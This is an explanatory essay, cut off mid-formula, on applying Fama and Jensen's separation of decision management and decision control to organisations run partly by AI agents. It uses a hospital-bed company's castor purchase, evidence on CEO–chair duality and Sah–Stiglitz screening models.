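# Separating decision management from decision control in AI-operated organisations

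## The four steps of a decision and the two roles that share them

An organisation commits its resources through decision management, which is proposing a course of action and carrying it out, and decision control, which is approving the proposal beforehand and judging the results afterwards. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) drew this distinction in *Separation of Ownership and Control* to explain how large companies, charities and mutual insurers survive even though the people who run them are mostly spending other people's money. They argued that such organisations survive because they assign the two roles to different people.

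The distinction dates from 1983 but now also applies to AI-operated organisations, in which AI agents carry out most of at least one step of the decision process. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions with tools to pursue a goal. Agents can draft a contract, approve an invoice, send a payment or check an account. Whether anyone still controls the decisions depends on which steps the agents carry out and who directs them.

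### One purchase, four steps

Fama and Jensen complained that economists tended to picture a firm as an entrepreneur who holds every decision right, and so paid little attention to the steps inside a decision. They distinguished four steps. Initiation is producing a proposal for using resources or making a contract. Ratification is choosing which proposals the organisation will carry out. Implementation is carrying out a ratified decision. Monitoring is measuring decision-makers' performance and applying rewards or penalties.

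Suppose a company that makes hospital beds is running short of castors. In the initiation step, the buyer, who works next to the assembly line, notices the shortage, collects quotes from three suppliers and writes a request for 2,000 castors at £7 each from one of them. In the ratification step, the finance manager checks the request against the budget and approves it. In the implementation step, the buyer places the order and, when the castors arrive, pays the £14,000. The monitoring step has two parts. At the end of the month, an accountant measures the buyer's performance by comparing the order, the delivery note, the invoice and the bank statement. The finance manager then uses the result to reward or penalise the buyer, perhaps with a higher spending limit or a warning. If the accountant finds that only 1,800 castors arrived and no one faces any consequences, the company has measured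 the buyer's performance but has not monitored it in the full sense of the definition.

Initiation and implementation together make up decision management. Fama and Jensen grouped them because organisations typically give both to the same people, as the bed company does with its buyer. Ratification and monitoring together make up decision control. A purchase passes back and forth between the two roles. The buyer initiates it, the finance manager ratifies it, the buyer implements it, and the accountant and the finance manager monitor it. At each of the three handovers, one role depends on what the other passes along.

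A more cautious company would have the buyer place the order and a clerk pay for it. The buyer and the clerk would then share implementation, but the line between management and control would stay where it was. Auditors have long preferred this kind of division, and Fama and Jensen cited their advice that an employee who bills customers should neither receive nor record the customers' payments.

### What counts as separation

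Under Fama and Jensen's test, the two roles are separate as long as no "individual agent" has "exclusive management and control rights over the same decisions". The test depends mostly on the words "same" and "exclusive".

The word "same" means that the test applies to one decision at a time, so whether an employee or an AI agent is a controller depends on the decision. The finance manager who ratifies the castors may propose new accounting software next week, and for that decision she holds decision management while the managing director holds decision control. Each level of a company hierarchy ratifies and monitors what the level below initiates and sends its own proposals to the level above, up to the board of directors.

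The word "exclusive" makes the test weaker than it may look. On Fama and Jensen's wording, separation fails only where the same individual is the sole holder of both the management rights and the control rights over a decision. The two groups of rights holders can therefore overlap, and they expected this in large companies, where the board would include several top managers whose proposals it ratifies.

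Suppose the bed company lets either the finance manager or the buyer approve any purchase under £20,000. The buyer's right to ratify is not exclusive, so the arrangement passes the test as worded. Yet she can request the castors, approve them, order them and pay for them before anyone else has looked. Accountants and security engineers close this gap with a rule called separation of duties, which forbids any single party to complete a sensitive transaction alone. In keeping with that rule, it is sensible to read "exclusive" in the test as describing any right that its holder can use without anyone else's agreement.

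A third word, "individual", was easy to apply in 1983 because human beings are easy to count. It is harder to apply to two AI agents that run on the same model with the same instructions. Giving them different job titles does not make them two individuals in any sense that would help the company's shareholders.

### Principals, agents and the people who bear the loss

The bed company's shareholders need some protection because the buyer is not spending her own money. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the standard vocabulary for this situation. A principal is someone who engages another to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide; the agent is the one who takes on the task. The shareholders are principals of the board, and further down the finance manager stands as principal to the buyer. Agency costs are what the relationship costs compared with an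 ideal in which the agent always decided as would be best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling defined them as a sum:

agency costs = monitoring expenditure + bonding expenditure + residual loss

In the bed company the monitoring expenditure includes the accountant's hours. Bonding expenditure is what the buyer spends to guarantee her own conduct, for instance on insurance that would repay the company if she stole from it. The residual loss is the harm from bad purchases that happen anyway. (Monitoring has a wider meaning in the 1976 paper than in the 1983 one. Jensen and Meckling counted budget limits and operating rules under it, so the finance manager's time spent approving requests would be monitoring expenditure for them, although the step itself is ratification.)

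Residual claimants are entitled to whatever remains after the organisation has made all its promised payments, so they bear the risk. If the bed company takes in £5,000,000 in a year and owes £4,700,000 in wages, bills and interest, its shareholders have a claim on the remaining £300,000. If the buyer pays 50p too much for each castor, their claim falls by £1,000, while everyone else still receives what they were promised. A buyer who owned 1% of the shares would bear £10 of that loss. If she owned the whole company, she would bear all of it, so nobody would need to watch her on the shareholders' behalf.

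Shareholders are poorly placed to choose the castors because they lack specific knowledge, which is detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. The buyer knows that the cheapest supplier's castors cracked last winter on the wet loading ramp, and that the foreman distrusts the second cheapest supplier for reasons he has never written down. It makes sense to leave initiation with her, but her knowledge also makes her harder to check, since the finance manager sees only three prices and a recommendation. Fama and Jensen argue that separation is efficient in some cases because of how this knowledge is spread and because of the position of the residual claimants.

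Economists and engineers mean different things by "agent", so it is fair to doubt whether agency theory applies to AI agents. Jensen and Meckling wrote about people and derived the conflict from the premise that both sides pursue their own interests, and whether an AI system has interests at all is contested. But Kathleen Eisenhardt's later, looser definition, quoted in TheoryHub's *Agency Theory*, requires only that one "party" delegate work to another, and software can be the party that receives the work. Jensen and Meckling also measured the residual loss by the difference between the agent's decisions and those that would serve the principal best. If a purchasing system orders the castors that crack, the shareholders lose the same money whether the cause was greed, a misread instruction or a mistake. The analogy fails for bonding, because an AI agent has no savings to pledge and buys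 no insurance, so any guarantee has to come from the company that built it or the company that uses it.

### Three ways to give the purchase to AI agents

AI agents can handle the same order for 2,000 castors in very different ways. The table compares three arrangements with the ordinary company. The "operator" in the last column is the person or AI system that actually directs an organisation's actions, whatever the official titles; here it is a person.

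| Step | Ordinary company | AI management, human control | AI management, AI control | One person directing every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Buyer requests the castors | Purchasing agent requests them | Purchasing agent requests them | Purchasing agent, as the operator instructs |
| Ratification | Finance manager approves | Finance manager approves | Approving agent approves | Approving agent, as the operator instructs |
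| Implementation | Buyer orders and pays | Purchasing agent orders and pays | Purchasing agent orders and pays | Purchasing agent, as the operator instructs |
| Monitoring | Accountant reconciles; finance manager judges the buyer | Accountant reconciles; finance manager widens or cuts the purchasing agent's authority | Auditing agent reconciles and adjusts the purchasing agent's authority | Auditing agent, as the operator instructs |

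Under AI management with human control, the main change is that a purchasing agent replaces the company's buyer. The agent cannot ratify its own request, so the arrangement passes the test as long as the finance manager actually makes the decision.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a similar division in its own research. *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some big enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In the 1983 terminology, people keep ratification and the AI agents do much of the implementation.

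It is less clear who handles initiation. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced by type of research work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who originates proposals, since a proposal may take a paragraph and the code to test it thousands of lines. People also intervened after approving tasks. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The measurement was partly automated, as OpenAI used an AI-based classifier to estimate how often the agents succeeded.

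OpenAI's next report, the 18 November instalment of *Research acceleration*, estimated that the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relayed the company's caution that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over. OpenAI maintained that humans are "still central to AI development". The agents did best, at 79%, on "monitoring training runs", but this involves watching a computation for faults, whereas monitoring in decision control means measuring and rewarding the performance of those who decided to run it.

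The origin of the ideas reveals more about how the roles are divided. For GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Because these are recollections by a company's own staff about its own product, they support only the modest conclusion that people have begun to share initiation with AI in one part of OpenAI's research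 but, by the company's account, not ratification.

When AI agents hold both management and control, no person approves the purchase of the castors. The shareholders still own the company and still lose the £1,000 if the price is too high, but the approving agent is now between them and the purchasing agent, much as an AI chief executive supervised an AI shopkeeper in one experiment with an AI-run shop. Whether this is separation depends on how we count individuals. An approving agent with its own information, its own instructions and a different underlying model has some claim to be a second party. If both agents are copies of one model and read the same supplier's quote in the same way, the second approval may add no independent judgement. And if a single AI system writes the instructions for all the others, that system is the operator, and M and C have shrunk to one member again.

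The same thing happens when one person directs AI agents in every role. The company's records may look in order, with a request from the purchasing agent, an approval from the approving agent and a clean reconciliation from the auditing agent, but the operator wrote the instructions for all three. If the approving agent turns down the castors, she can rewrite its spending rule and have her approval within an hour. She holds exclusive management and control rights over the purchase, so the arrangement fails the test however many agents took part. This need not harm anyone if she owns the whole company, because she risks only her own money, like a shopkeeper who orders, pays and keeps the books, but it becomes a problem when the residual claim belongs to somebody else.

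This arrangement can exist on a small scale within large organisations. At peak times in October, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running four or more agents at once, according to Infobae. If a researcher has one agent write an experiment, a second run it and a third check the code, the researcher holds every role in that small decision, even though other people decide whether to build the result into the next model.

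## Why separating the roles protects those who bear the risk

A shopkeeper risks only her own money, a safeguard that large companies lack. In 1776 Adam Smith called company directors "managers rather of other people's money than of their own" (quoted in Marks 1998). He observed that joint-stock companies in foreign trade had seldom been able to compete with private merchants. Two centuries later joint-stock companies dominated much of the economy, and economists had to explain why.

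Fama and Jensen answered with two hypotheses about which organisations survive. If the people who manage an organisation's decisions do not bear the risk, the organisation will separate decision control from decision management. If a few people hold both roles, they will also hold most of the residual claims. Fama and Jensen assumed that, unless some authority dictates otherwise, the form of organisation that survives in a line of business is the one that supplies what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. They therefore had to show that each arrangement costs less than the alternative in the circumstances where they predicted it.

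### What investors pay for unchecked managers

Suppose the company that makes hospital beds could earn £300,000 a year for its shareholders. Investors who want a 10% return would pay £3 million for it. If the managers check their own decisions, investors might expect them to waste £60,000 a year on overpriced castors and favours to friends, and would offer only £2.4 million. Now suppose a board and an accountant cost £25,000 a year and cut the waste to £10,000. Shareholders can then expect £265,000 a year, and the company is worth £2.65 million.

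If the founders are selling the shares, they gain £250,000 by giving up the right to check themselves, because buyers who foresee the waste will deduct it from the price. The founders therefore have a reason to want the separation even if they don't care about the shareholders' welfare. A company with credible checks can also raise money on better terms than a rival without them, and Fama and Jensen meant this kind of advantage when they wrote of survival.

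By contrast, when two sisters design, build and sell beds from a workshop, it is cheaper to let them hold both roles. They know everything that bears on their decisions, and an outsider would have to learn it before checking them. But outsiders would then pay little for shares in the workshop, for the reason just given, so the sisters keep the shares themselves, and their ownership replaces the board and the accountant. Fama and Jensen allowed for a few other shareholders, mainly relatives and close business associates, who can easily watch and discipline the owners because they have dealt with them for a long time.

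*A Taxonomy of the Modern Corporation* (Maloney, 2000) notes that concert promoters typically borrow from subscribers at high interest and keep the residual claim. It is extremely hard for these lenders to ratify or monitor a concert, so the promoter takes the first loss if nobody comes.

Restricting the residual claims in this way has drawbacks. The workshop has to choose its decision-makers partly for their wealth and their willingness to risk it, rather than for skill alone. The sisters also have most of their savings in one business. Suppose those savings come to £350,000, and the sisters could buy a welding machine that is equally likely to gain them £500,000 or lose them £300,000. On average it gains £100,000, and shareholders who each held a small part of the workshop among many other investments would want it, but the sisters may sensibly refuse. Fama and Jensen expected closely held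 firms to pass up some risky projects that would lower their costs, and to compete less well as a result.

### Where the knowledge is and how many people bear the loss

Which arrangement costs less depends first on who has the specific knowledge. Fama and Jensen called an organisation "noncomplex" if one or a few people hold the knowledge relevant to its decisions, and "complex" if that knowledge is spread among people at every level. Size is only a rough guide to complexity. A small research university may be complex because each department knows things that the administrators do not. A mutual fund, which pools many investors' money in one set of investments, may be huge but noncomplex, because a few managers have all the relevant knowledge.

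In a complex organisation, it is easier to let the people with the relevant knowledge make decisions than to pass that knowledge to the top. This is why the bed company lets the buyer choose the castors. Checking decisions also takes knowledge that is spread across the organisation. The foreman knows whether the new castors roll, and the finance manager knows what the budget allows. So a complex organisation delegates both decision management and decision control, and separates them at each level.

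The number of residual claimants matters because ratifying and monitoring take time. One rich investor who owned the bed company but left its management to others could approve the large purchases and judge the managers herself, and the roles would still be separate. If 2,000 shareholders each spent half an hour on a single proposal, it would take 1,000 hours in total, so shareholders delegate these tasks. Large organisations tend to have many claimants because they have more risk to share and need more wealth to back their promises to employees and lenders.

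Small shareholders also have little reason to do the work. Marks imagined a shareholder who holds 0.01% of a company that would gain $10,000,000 from better managers. Her part of the gain would be $1,000, but campaigning for the other shareholders' votes would cost $100,000. Most of the other shareholders would not read her arguments, because no single vote is likely to matter. If she has a 10% chance of winning, and the company repays her expenses only if she wins, her expected gain is $100 and her expected expense is $90,000.

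Scattered knowledge and scattered claims usually occur together, but cases with only one of them are more informative. A small theatre charity may depend on an artistic director who chooses the performers, judges their work and makes most of the decisions. If only knowledge mattered, it would make sense to give her both roles. But because the money comes from donors, Fama and Jensen expected a board above her, and small arts charities generally do have one. Conversely, a complex company whose top managers own most of the shares can do without outside control at the top, but still needs separation further down, where employees spend the owners' money.

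### The devices and the motives behind them

Requiring one person to approve what another proposes achieves little if the approver does not care. Fama and Jensen therefore described a set of devices that each give someone a reason to check.

The most familiar way to separate the roles is the company hierarchy, with its budgets and accounts. It relies on people at every level wanting pay and promotion. The buyer wants a good report from the finance manager, who must also want to write an accurate one. The company therefore has to reward her for how well she checks the buyer as well as for her own proposals.

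Colleagues supplement the hierarchy by watching one another. People who work together easily learn who is careless and who is padding invoices, while their superiors would need much more effort to find out. Fama and Jensen argued that employees share this information because they compete for advancement inside the organisation. Employees want to raise the value of their skills to present and future employers, and they welcome information from colleagues as long as they believe nobody can systematically fool the evaluators. Employees also watch their superiors. Maloney argued that junior managers who think their seniors are doing badly leave early to protect their own reputations, so heavy turnover among juniors is a warning about the people above them.

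A board sits at the top, with the power to hire, dismiss and pay the senior managers and to ratify and monitor the largest decisions. Because the board is a group, a chief executive who wants to collude with its members must win over several people. The senior managers who sit on it can report on one another's performance as well as their own. The board must protect these managers from reprisals to keep them candid, which is why Fama and Jensen thought such managers could effectively lose their jobs only with the board's consent.

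Outside directors, who hold no management post in the company, settle disputes among the insiders and handle matters such as executive pay, where the managers' interests conflict most sharply with the shareholders'. Their fees may be small, but Fama and Jensen argued that they care about their reputations. Most are senior people in other organisations, and a seat on a well-run board shows their skill at controlling decisions, while a public failure harms their standing. This motive is the most fragile of the set, because Fama and Jensen also thought it natural for internal managers to nominate the outside directors when the control system works well, and a director who hopes for more invitations may do better with a reputation for being agreeable.

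If the board fails, a takeover may rescue the shareholders. A bidder buys enough shares, or wins enough shareholders' votes, to replace the managers. If waste has cut the bed company's value from £3,000,000 to £2,400,000, a bidder can pay £2,700,000, end the waste and keep the remaining £300,000 as profit. Managers who know this have a reason to avoid waste. As Marks pointed out, this works only if bad management shows up in the share price.

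Investors in a mutual fund have a simpler remedy. They can redeem their shares at any time for their part of the fund's value in cash, which takes assets away from the managers. Each investor can do this without persuading anyone to join her, and her interest in her own savings gives her a motive to. A dissatisfied shareholder in the bed company can only sell to somebody else, which leaves the factory and the bank account under the same managers.

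Promotion, reputation and fear of dismissal motivate people who have careers. An AI agent that approves invoices has no career, so a company that fills its hierarchy with AI agents cannot assume that those in the hierarchy still have a reason to check decisions. Takeovers and redemption depend less on who does the work inside the company, because outside investors have the motive to use them.

### One pattern in five kinds of organisation

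Fama and Jensen supported their hypotheses by comparing organisations that raise and spend money in very different ways. Their "open corporation" is a company whose shares anyone can buy and sell. A "financial mutual" is an insurer, savings bank or fund whose customers are its residual claimants.

| Organisation | Who bears the risk | Who controls the largest decisions | What supports or replaces that control |
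|---|---|---|---|
| Open corporation | Shareholders, who need play no other part | A board of managers and outside experts | Share prices and takeovers |
| Large professional partnership | The partners | A committee of partners | Shared liability; partners elect the committee |
| Financial mutual | Policyholders, depositors or fund investors | A board, often a passive one | Redemption |
| Nonprofit | Nobody has a residual claim; donors' gifts are at stake | A board composed mainly of donors | Board members' own continuing gifts of money or time |
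| Catholic Church | Nobody has a residual claim; donors' gifts are at stake | The clergy, up to the Pope | Vows, lifetime support and specialised training |

The differences between boards are better evidence for the theory than the fact that boards are common. Open corporations can risk putting managers on the board because a takeover remains possible if the board becomes complacent. Nobody can take over a charity by buying its shares, so Fama and Jensen argued that a charity's board would need other safeguards. They observed that charities seldom give managers a vote on the board and generally fill it with substantial donors, who serve without pay. Universities go further and appoint their deans and presidents for fixed terms, so they are evaluated even if nobody has complained.

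Partnerships of lawyers or accountants illustrate both hypotheses. A small team handles each case or audit and largely controls its own decisions, because only the team knows the client. The firm therefore restricts the residual claims to the partners, who share liability for one another's mistakes and so have good reason to monitor each other. But in a large firm, each partner also depends on hundreds of decisions by people she does not supervise, so the partners have a committee ratify and monitor decisions above the level of the single case. They need few outside experts on it, because they understand the business and see the results of the committee's decisions directly.

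Mutuals can function with weak boards. Depositors can withdraw their money, so they have little reason to attend annual meetings. Fama and Jensen cited an account of two American savings associations whose meetings had attracted four depositors in total over more than a decade. The boards mostly guard against fraud and theft, since there may be nothing left to redeem by the time investors learn of a theft.

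The Roman Catholic Church was the only donor-financed nonprofit Fama and Jensen knew of in which no board of important donors had real power over decisions. Its parish councils only advise. Fama and Jensen argued that the priests' terms of service partly make up for this. Celibacy removes the temptation to divert donations to a family, and training in Catholic theology is worth little to other employers, so a priest's welfare depends on the Church's survival. They saw the lay councils of Protestant churches as a different solution to the same problem, and predicted that the Catholic Church would need similar councils to survive if it allowed its priests to marry.

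Fama and Jensen classified surviving organisations. They drew no sample, counted no failures and measured neither the amount of separation nor its effect on costs. The range of their comparison is impressive, since one idea explains both who sits on a charity's board and why few people attend a savings bank's annual meeting. But a classification makes it easy to explain exceptions away. The Church lacks the expected board, so they treat its vows as the substitute. Some companies appear to have a single dominant chief executive, and Fama and Jensen supposed that most of these executives were good at working with the control system and that the other companies would suffer in competition. Without an independent way to tell the two kinds of executive apart, almost any company fits the theory. The prediction about married priests is valuable because it could turn out to be wrong.

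### Testing the theory on company chairs

The obvious statistical test is to compare companies that split the posts of chief executive and chair with those that combine them. The chief executive leads decision management, and the chair leads the board, which holds decision control. Many American companies give both posts to one person, which researchers call CEO duality. If the theory is right and the titles reflect the roles, companies that split the posts should do better, other things being equal.

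Some early studies found this. One compared 141 companies over six years and reported consistently better accounting results where different people held the posts, but it did not control for anything else that might affect performance. Brickley, Coles and Jarrell (1997) checked the result in *Leadership structure*, using 661 large American companies. In 1988, one person held both posts in 535 of them, different people held the posts in 93, and 33 had no chair.

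Brickley and colleagues found no advantage for companies that split the posts of chief executive and chair. In 1988 the median return on capital, roughly a year's profit before interest as a percentage of the money invested in the business, was 13.8% with split posts and 15.2% with combined posts. Over the next three years it was 12.4% with split posts and 12.6% with combined ones. Shareholders' median annual return over those three years was 9.1% with split posts and 13.5% with combined ones. After subtracting the typical return in each company's industry, split posts were ahead by 4.0% to 2.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also ran eight regressions that allowed for the company's size, the chief executive's time in the post and whether the company was a financial one. Combining the posts was associated with better performance in seven of them, and the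 association was statistically significant in three of those seven.

Brickley and colleagues also examined how share prices responded to 264 announcements between 1984 and 1991 that a company was splitting or combining the posts. They measured the price change over two days, beyond what market movements would explain. Shares rose by an average of 0.72% for the 102 companies that split the posts and 0.14% for the 162 that combined them, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. For the 61 splits that coincided with no other company news, shares fell by an average of 0.71%. That fall was significant in one statistical test, but not in tests less sensitive to a few extreme cases. Investors may have expected some of the changes, and a change of leaders may also reveal something about the company's prospects, so they offered the result only as tentative support for the view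 that the structure makes no difference.

Larger surveys of the evidence also offer little support to those who want to separate the posts of chief executive and chair. *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) pooled 31 studies of the two posts, covering 69 samples and 12,915 observations, and found little evidence of any systematic relationship with financial performance. Accounting for company size and how researchers measured performance did not change this. *CEO Duality* (Krause, Semadeni and Cannella, 2014) reviewed the field again and concluded that much about combining the posts remains poorly understood. *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance* (Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues, 2026) observed that several meta-analyses had still not established a systematic link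 between board characteristics and financial performance. *CEO tenure is more important than the CEO chair debate* (FCLTGlobal, 2026) reports that combined posts often have no measurable effect and sometimes accompany weaker results, largely because of other governance problems.

Job titles are a poor measure of whether a company separates management from control, so evidence based on them doesn't show that separation has no effect. Of the 93 companies that had different people as chair and chief executive in 1988, only 17 had a chair who had never worked for the company or an affiliate. In 61, the chair was a former chief executive or president. Many of these companies were "passing the baton", a practice in which the old chief executive stays on as chair while the board tries out the successor, who also becomes chair if she does well.

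Brickley and colleagues followed 50 fairly new chief executives who were not yet chairs. Within five years, 24 had also become chair and seven had left the company. While they were chief executive only, the median annual shareholder return was 5.38% for those who became chair and −28.38% for those who left. A simple comparison of split and combined posts can mislead, because companies that give the chair to successful chief executives move them into the combined group and leave the doubtful cases in the split group. This undermines the early studies, but it also weakens Brickley and colleagues' evidence that combined posts go with better performance, since in some companies the good performance came first.

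Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud, had separated the roles of chair and chief executive. The management professor Michael Useem told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling held the two positions. Lay, the chair, had been chief executive before Skilling, so he was supposed to control a management that he had built.

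Job titles can also make the roles look less separate than they are. When a chief executive chairs the board, the other directors can still dismiss her, and committees set her pay and oversee the audit. Brickley and colleagues pointed out that separation disappears entirely only if the chief executive is the board's sole member. They listed five large companies, including IBM and General Motors, whose boards had recently removed a chief executive who was also chair.

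Since 1988, split posts have become a somewhat better sign that the chair is independent. *Separation Anxiety* (2014) reports that by 2012 about 43% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had split the posts, but only 23% had a chair who was neither a current nor a former executive. *CEO/Chair Leadership* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that by 2025 the proportion with combined posts had fallen to 42% and the proportion with independent chairs had risen to 39%. FCLTGlobal counted 46% with combined posts at the end of that year. On these figures, independent chairs led about a fifth of the boards with split posts in 1988, about half in 2012 and two-thirds in 2025, although the samples and definitions differ.

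The same trend is a problem for arguments based on survival as evidence of efficiency. Brickley and colleagues reasoned that combining the posts was probably efficient because the practice was so widespread and durable. Most large companies have since abandoned it, so the same reasoning would now favour splitting them. Circumstances may have changed, or boards may be following fashion and pressure from shareholders. In *Do Boards Think and Act Like Organization Theorists*, Krause and Semadeni tested whether S&P 500 boards fit their leadership structure to the company's environment as an established theory recommends, and found that the boards did the exact opposite. Either that theory is wrong or a structure's popularity is weak evidence of its merits. Fama and Jensen's comparison also relies on survival as evidence, though it covers more kinds of organisation over longer periods.

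### What a strict controller costs

Even an independent chair may not see control as their job. Krause (2016), in *Being the CEO's boss*, quotes a business leader who thought the chair's role was to "help the board be productive, help the CEO be successful". Boards advise as well as control, and the two tasks can interfere with each other.

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled this conflict in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). The chief executive knows things that the board does not. If she shares them, the board can give her better advice, but it can also interfere more effectively with projects she wants to keep. Suppose that good advice is worth 4 points to her and that she loses 20 points when the board takes over a project. If a lenient board would take over one project in ten once it knew the facts, she would lose 2 points on average, which is less than the advice is worth,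 so she shares what she knows. If a strict board would take over three in ten, she would lose 6, so she keeps quiet. The strict board then lacks the information it needs to advise or control well. Shareholders may therefore do better with a board that is friendlier to management than the one they would choose if the board did not depend on the chief executive for information.

Fama and Jensen have a reasonable reply. They wanted senior managers on the board because those managers hold the specific knowledge, and they expected the board to gather information from lower levels too, so that the chief executive would not be its only source. Adams and Ferreira's argument also concerns how strict the board should be, and a lenient board still keeps control separate from management. But the reply works only if the other sources know what the chief executive knows and dare to report it. If she alone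 understands a project, the board has to choose between checking her more strictly and being better informed.

Brickley and colleagues pointed out that somebody also has to watch an independent chair. A chair who can dismiss the chief executive can use that power for her own benefit, and she rarely has as much money and reputation at stake in the company as the chief executive does. The 17 independent chairs in their sample suggest how companies deal with this. Eleven were at financial companies, where they had served on the board for an average of 17.5 years, and eight of those eleven owned more of the company than its chief executive did. Most of the other six, or their families, were large shareholders or had been with the company from the start. Companies seem to have trusted the post mainly to outsiders who already knew the business and bore some of the risk, as one would expect if Fama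 and Jensen were right about knowledge and residual claims.

Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire pressed the point furthest in *Principal Costs* (2017). They objected that economists had counted the damage done by managers in control and neglected the damage done by investors in control. They proposed that a company should minimise the sum of the two:

total control costs = principal costs + agent costs

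Principal costs arise when investors exercise control, and agent costs arise when managers do. Both can come from honest mistakes or conflicts of interest. If the bed company's shareholders overrule the buyer and insist on the cheapest castors, and the castors crack, the loss is a principal cost caused by a mistake. If one large shareholder also owns a castor factory and presses the company to buy from it, the loss is a principal cost caused by a conflict of interest. Moving power from managers to investors lowers agent costs but raises principal costs. Goshen and Squire argued that the best balance differs from company to company, which would mean that no single set of rules about boards suits them all.

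Much of this is compatible with the 1983 theory. Fama and Jensen acknowledged that checks and balances have costs, and said that shareholders delegate control to a board partly because most shareholders are not qualified to exercise it. A director or finance manager who wrongly rejects a good proposal is acting for the shareholders, so the mistake already counts as an agency cost. Goshen and Squire add most where the residual claimants exercise control themselves. Fama and Jensen thought that an owner who ratified and monitored her managers' decisions could keep control "direct and simple", but they did not consider what it would cost her to wrongly overrule them.

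## Ratification: how much a second judgement adds

A ratifier who refuses a good proposal costs the organisation money, just as one who approves a bad proposal does. Fama and Jensen explained who should ratify, but did not work out how many mistakes a second judgement prevents or adds. Sah and Stiglitz built a model that can be used to work this out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; journal version 1986). They assumed that everyone who judges projects makes mistakes, and studied how the arrangement of the judges affects the organisation's mistakes.

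### Two screeners, in series or in parallel

A screener in this model either accepts or rejects a project. Suppose two screeners each accept a particular project with probability p, and neither's judgement affects the other's.

If the screeners work in series, the second sees only the projects that the first accepts. A project goes ahead only if both accept it, which happens with probability p². Sah and Stiglitz called this a hierarchy. If the screeners work in parallel, a project that the first rejects goes to the second, who may still accept it. The probability of acceptance is then p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). Sah and Stiglitz called this a polyarchy and compared it to a market in which one firm can take up an idea that another has turned down.

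Ratification is screening in series, because the ratifier sees only the projects that the initiator has chosen to propose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bed company's staff could pursue 1,000 projects, 900 good and 100 bad. The initiator and the ratifier each accept 95% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones. The initiator alone would pass 855 good projects and 20 bad ones. An independent ratifier would reduce these to about 812 good projects and 4 bad ones.

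| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Projects the second screener reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator alone | 855 | 20 | 0 |
| Both must accept | 812 | 4 | 875 |
| Either may accept | 898 | 36 | 125 |

The ratifier stops 16 of the 20 bad projects but also refuses 43 good ones. She is much better than chance at recognising good projects, but most of the projects she refuses are good because so few of the proposals were bad.

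The series and parallel arrangements differ only when the screeners disagree, so Sah and Stiglitz suggested looking at the projects with mixed reviews. In the example, about 86 good projects and 32 bad ones get one acceptance and one rejection. These projects are profitable as a group if a bad project loses less than about 2.7 times what a good one gains. The company should then accept them, as it would in parallel. If a bad project loses more than that, the company should reject them, as in series. This comparison leaves out the cost of the reviews.

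### When a ratifier is worth her cost

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added that cost. In a hierarchy the higher level reviews only what the lower level has passed, so the bed company's ratifier has 875 proposals to read. She is worth having if the losses she prevents exceed the gains she forgoes plus the cost of her reviews. For each bad project, this means:

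loss per bad project > (good projects refused × gain per good project + reviews × cost per review) ÷ bad projects stopped

Suppose a good project earns £1,000 and a review costs £50. In units of £1,000, the right-hand side is (42.75 + 43.75) ÷ 16, or about 5.4, so ratification is worth its cost only if the average bad project loses more than about £5,400.

Parallel screening needs far fewer reviews here, because the second screener sees only the 125 projects that the initiator rejected. With the same costs, it beats the initiator alone if a bad project costs less than about 2.3. Between 2.3 and 5.4, the company does best to let the initiator decide alone. A rule that requires approval for every purchase is therefore hard to defend. The example supports the common practice of requiring approval only above a spending limit, as long as larger purchases risk larger losses relative to their gains.

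A ratifier also adds less when fewer proposals are bad. If only 10 of the 1,000 possible projects were bad, she would stop fewer than two of them and refuse 47 good ones, so a bad project would have to cost about 59 to justify her. Sah and Stiglitz proved more generally that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when projects are better or reviews are more expensive. Each extra level also adds less than the one before. In the original example, a third screener in series, with the same error rates, would read 816 proposals, stop about three of the remaining four bad projects and refuse another 41 good ones. She would be worth having only if a bad project cost more than about 25.

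A third person can do more good by hearing appeals. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) discusses research on structures between the two extremes, which can achieve better trade-offs but require consulting more people. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a specification for modelling organisations of people and AI agents, includes one such structure. A proposal goes ahead if every reviewer agrees with it, and otherwise a separate person makes the final decision. In the bed company, that person would see only the 59 proposals that the ratifier refused. If she judged them as accurately as the others did, and independently of them, she would restore about 41 good projects and 3 bad ones. The company would then have 853 good projects and 7 bad ones. The ratifier and the appeal together would pay for themselves once a bad project cost more than about 3.8.

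These figures all assume that the ratifier judges as well as the initiator, but a finance manager who has a few minutes to look at three prices and a recommendation is unlikely to.

### When both make the same mistake

The p² in the model is also correct only if the two judgements are independent, as Sah and Stiglitz noted. Two people who rely on the same misleading brochure are likely to accept the same bad project.

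*Recursive Organization Improvement* describes a simple way to represent this. With probability ρ, the two reviewers effectively share one judgement, so both accept a bad project with probability p. With probability 1 − ρ they judge separately, and both accept it with probability p². Together:

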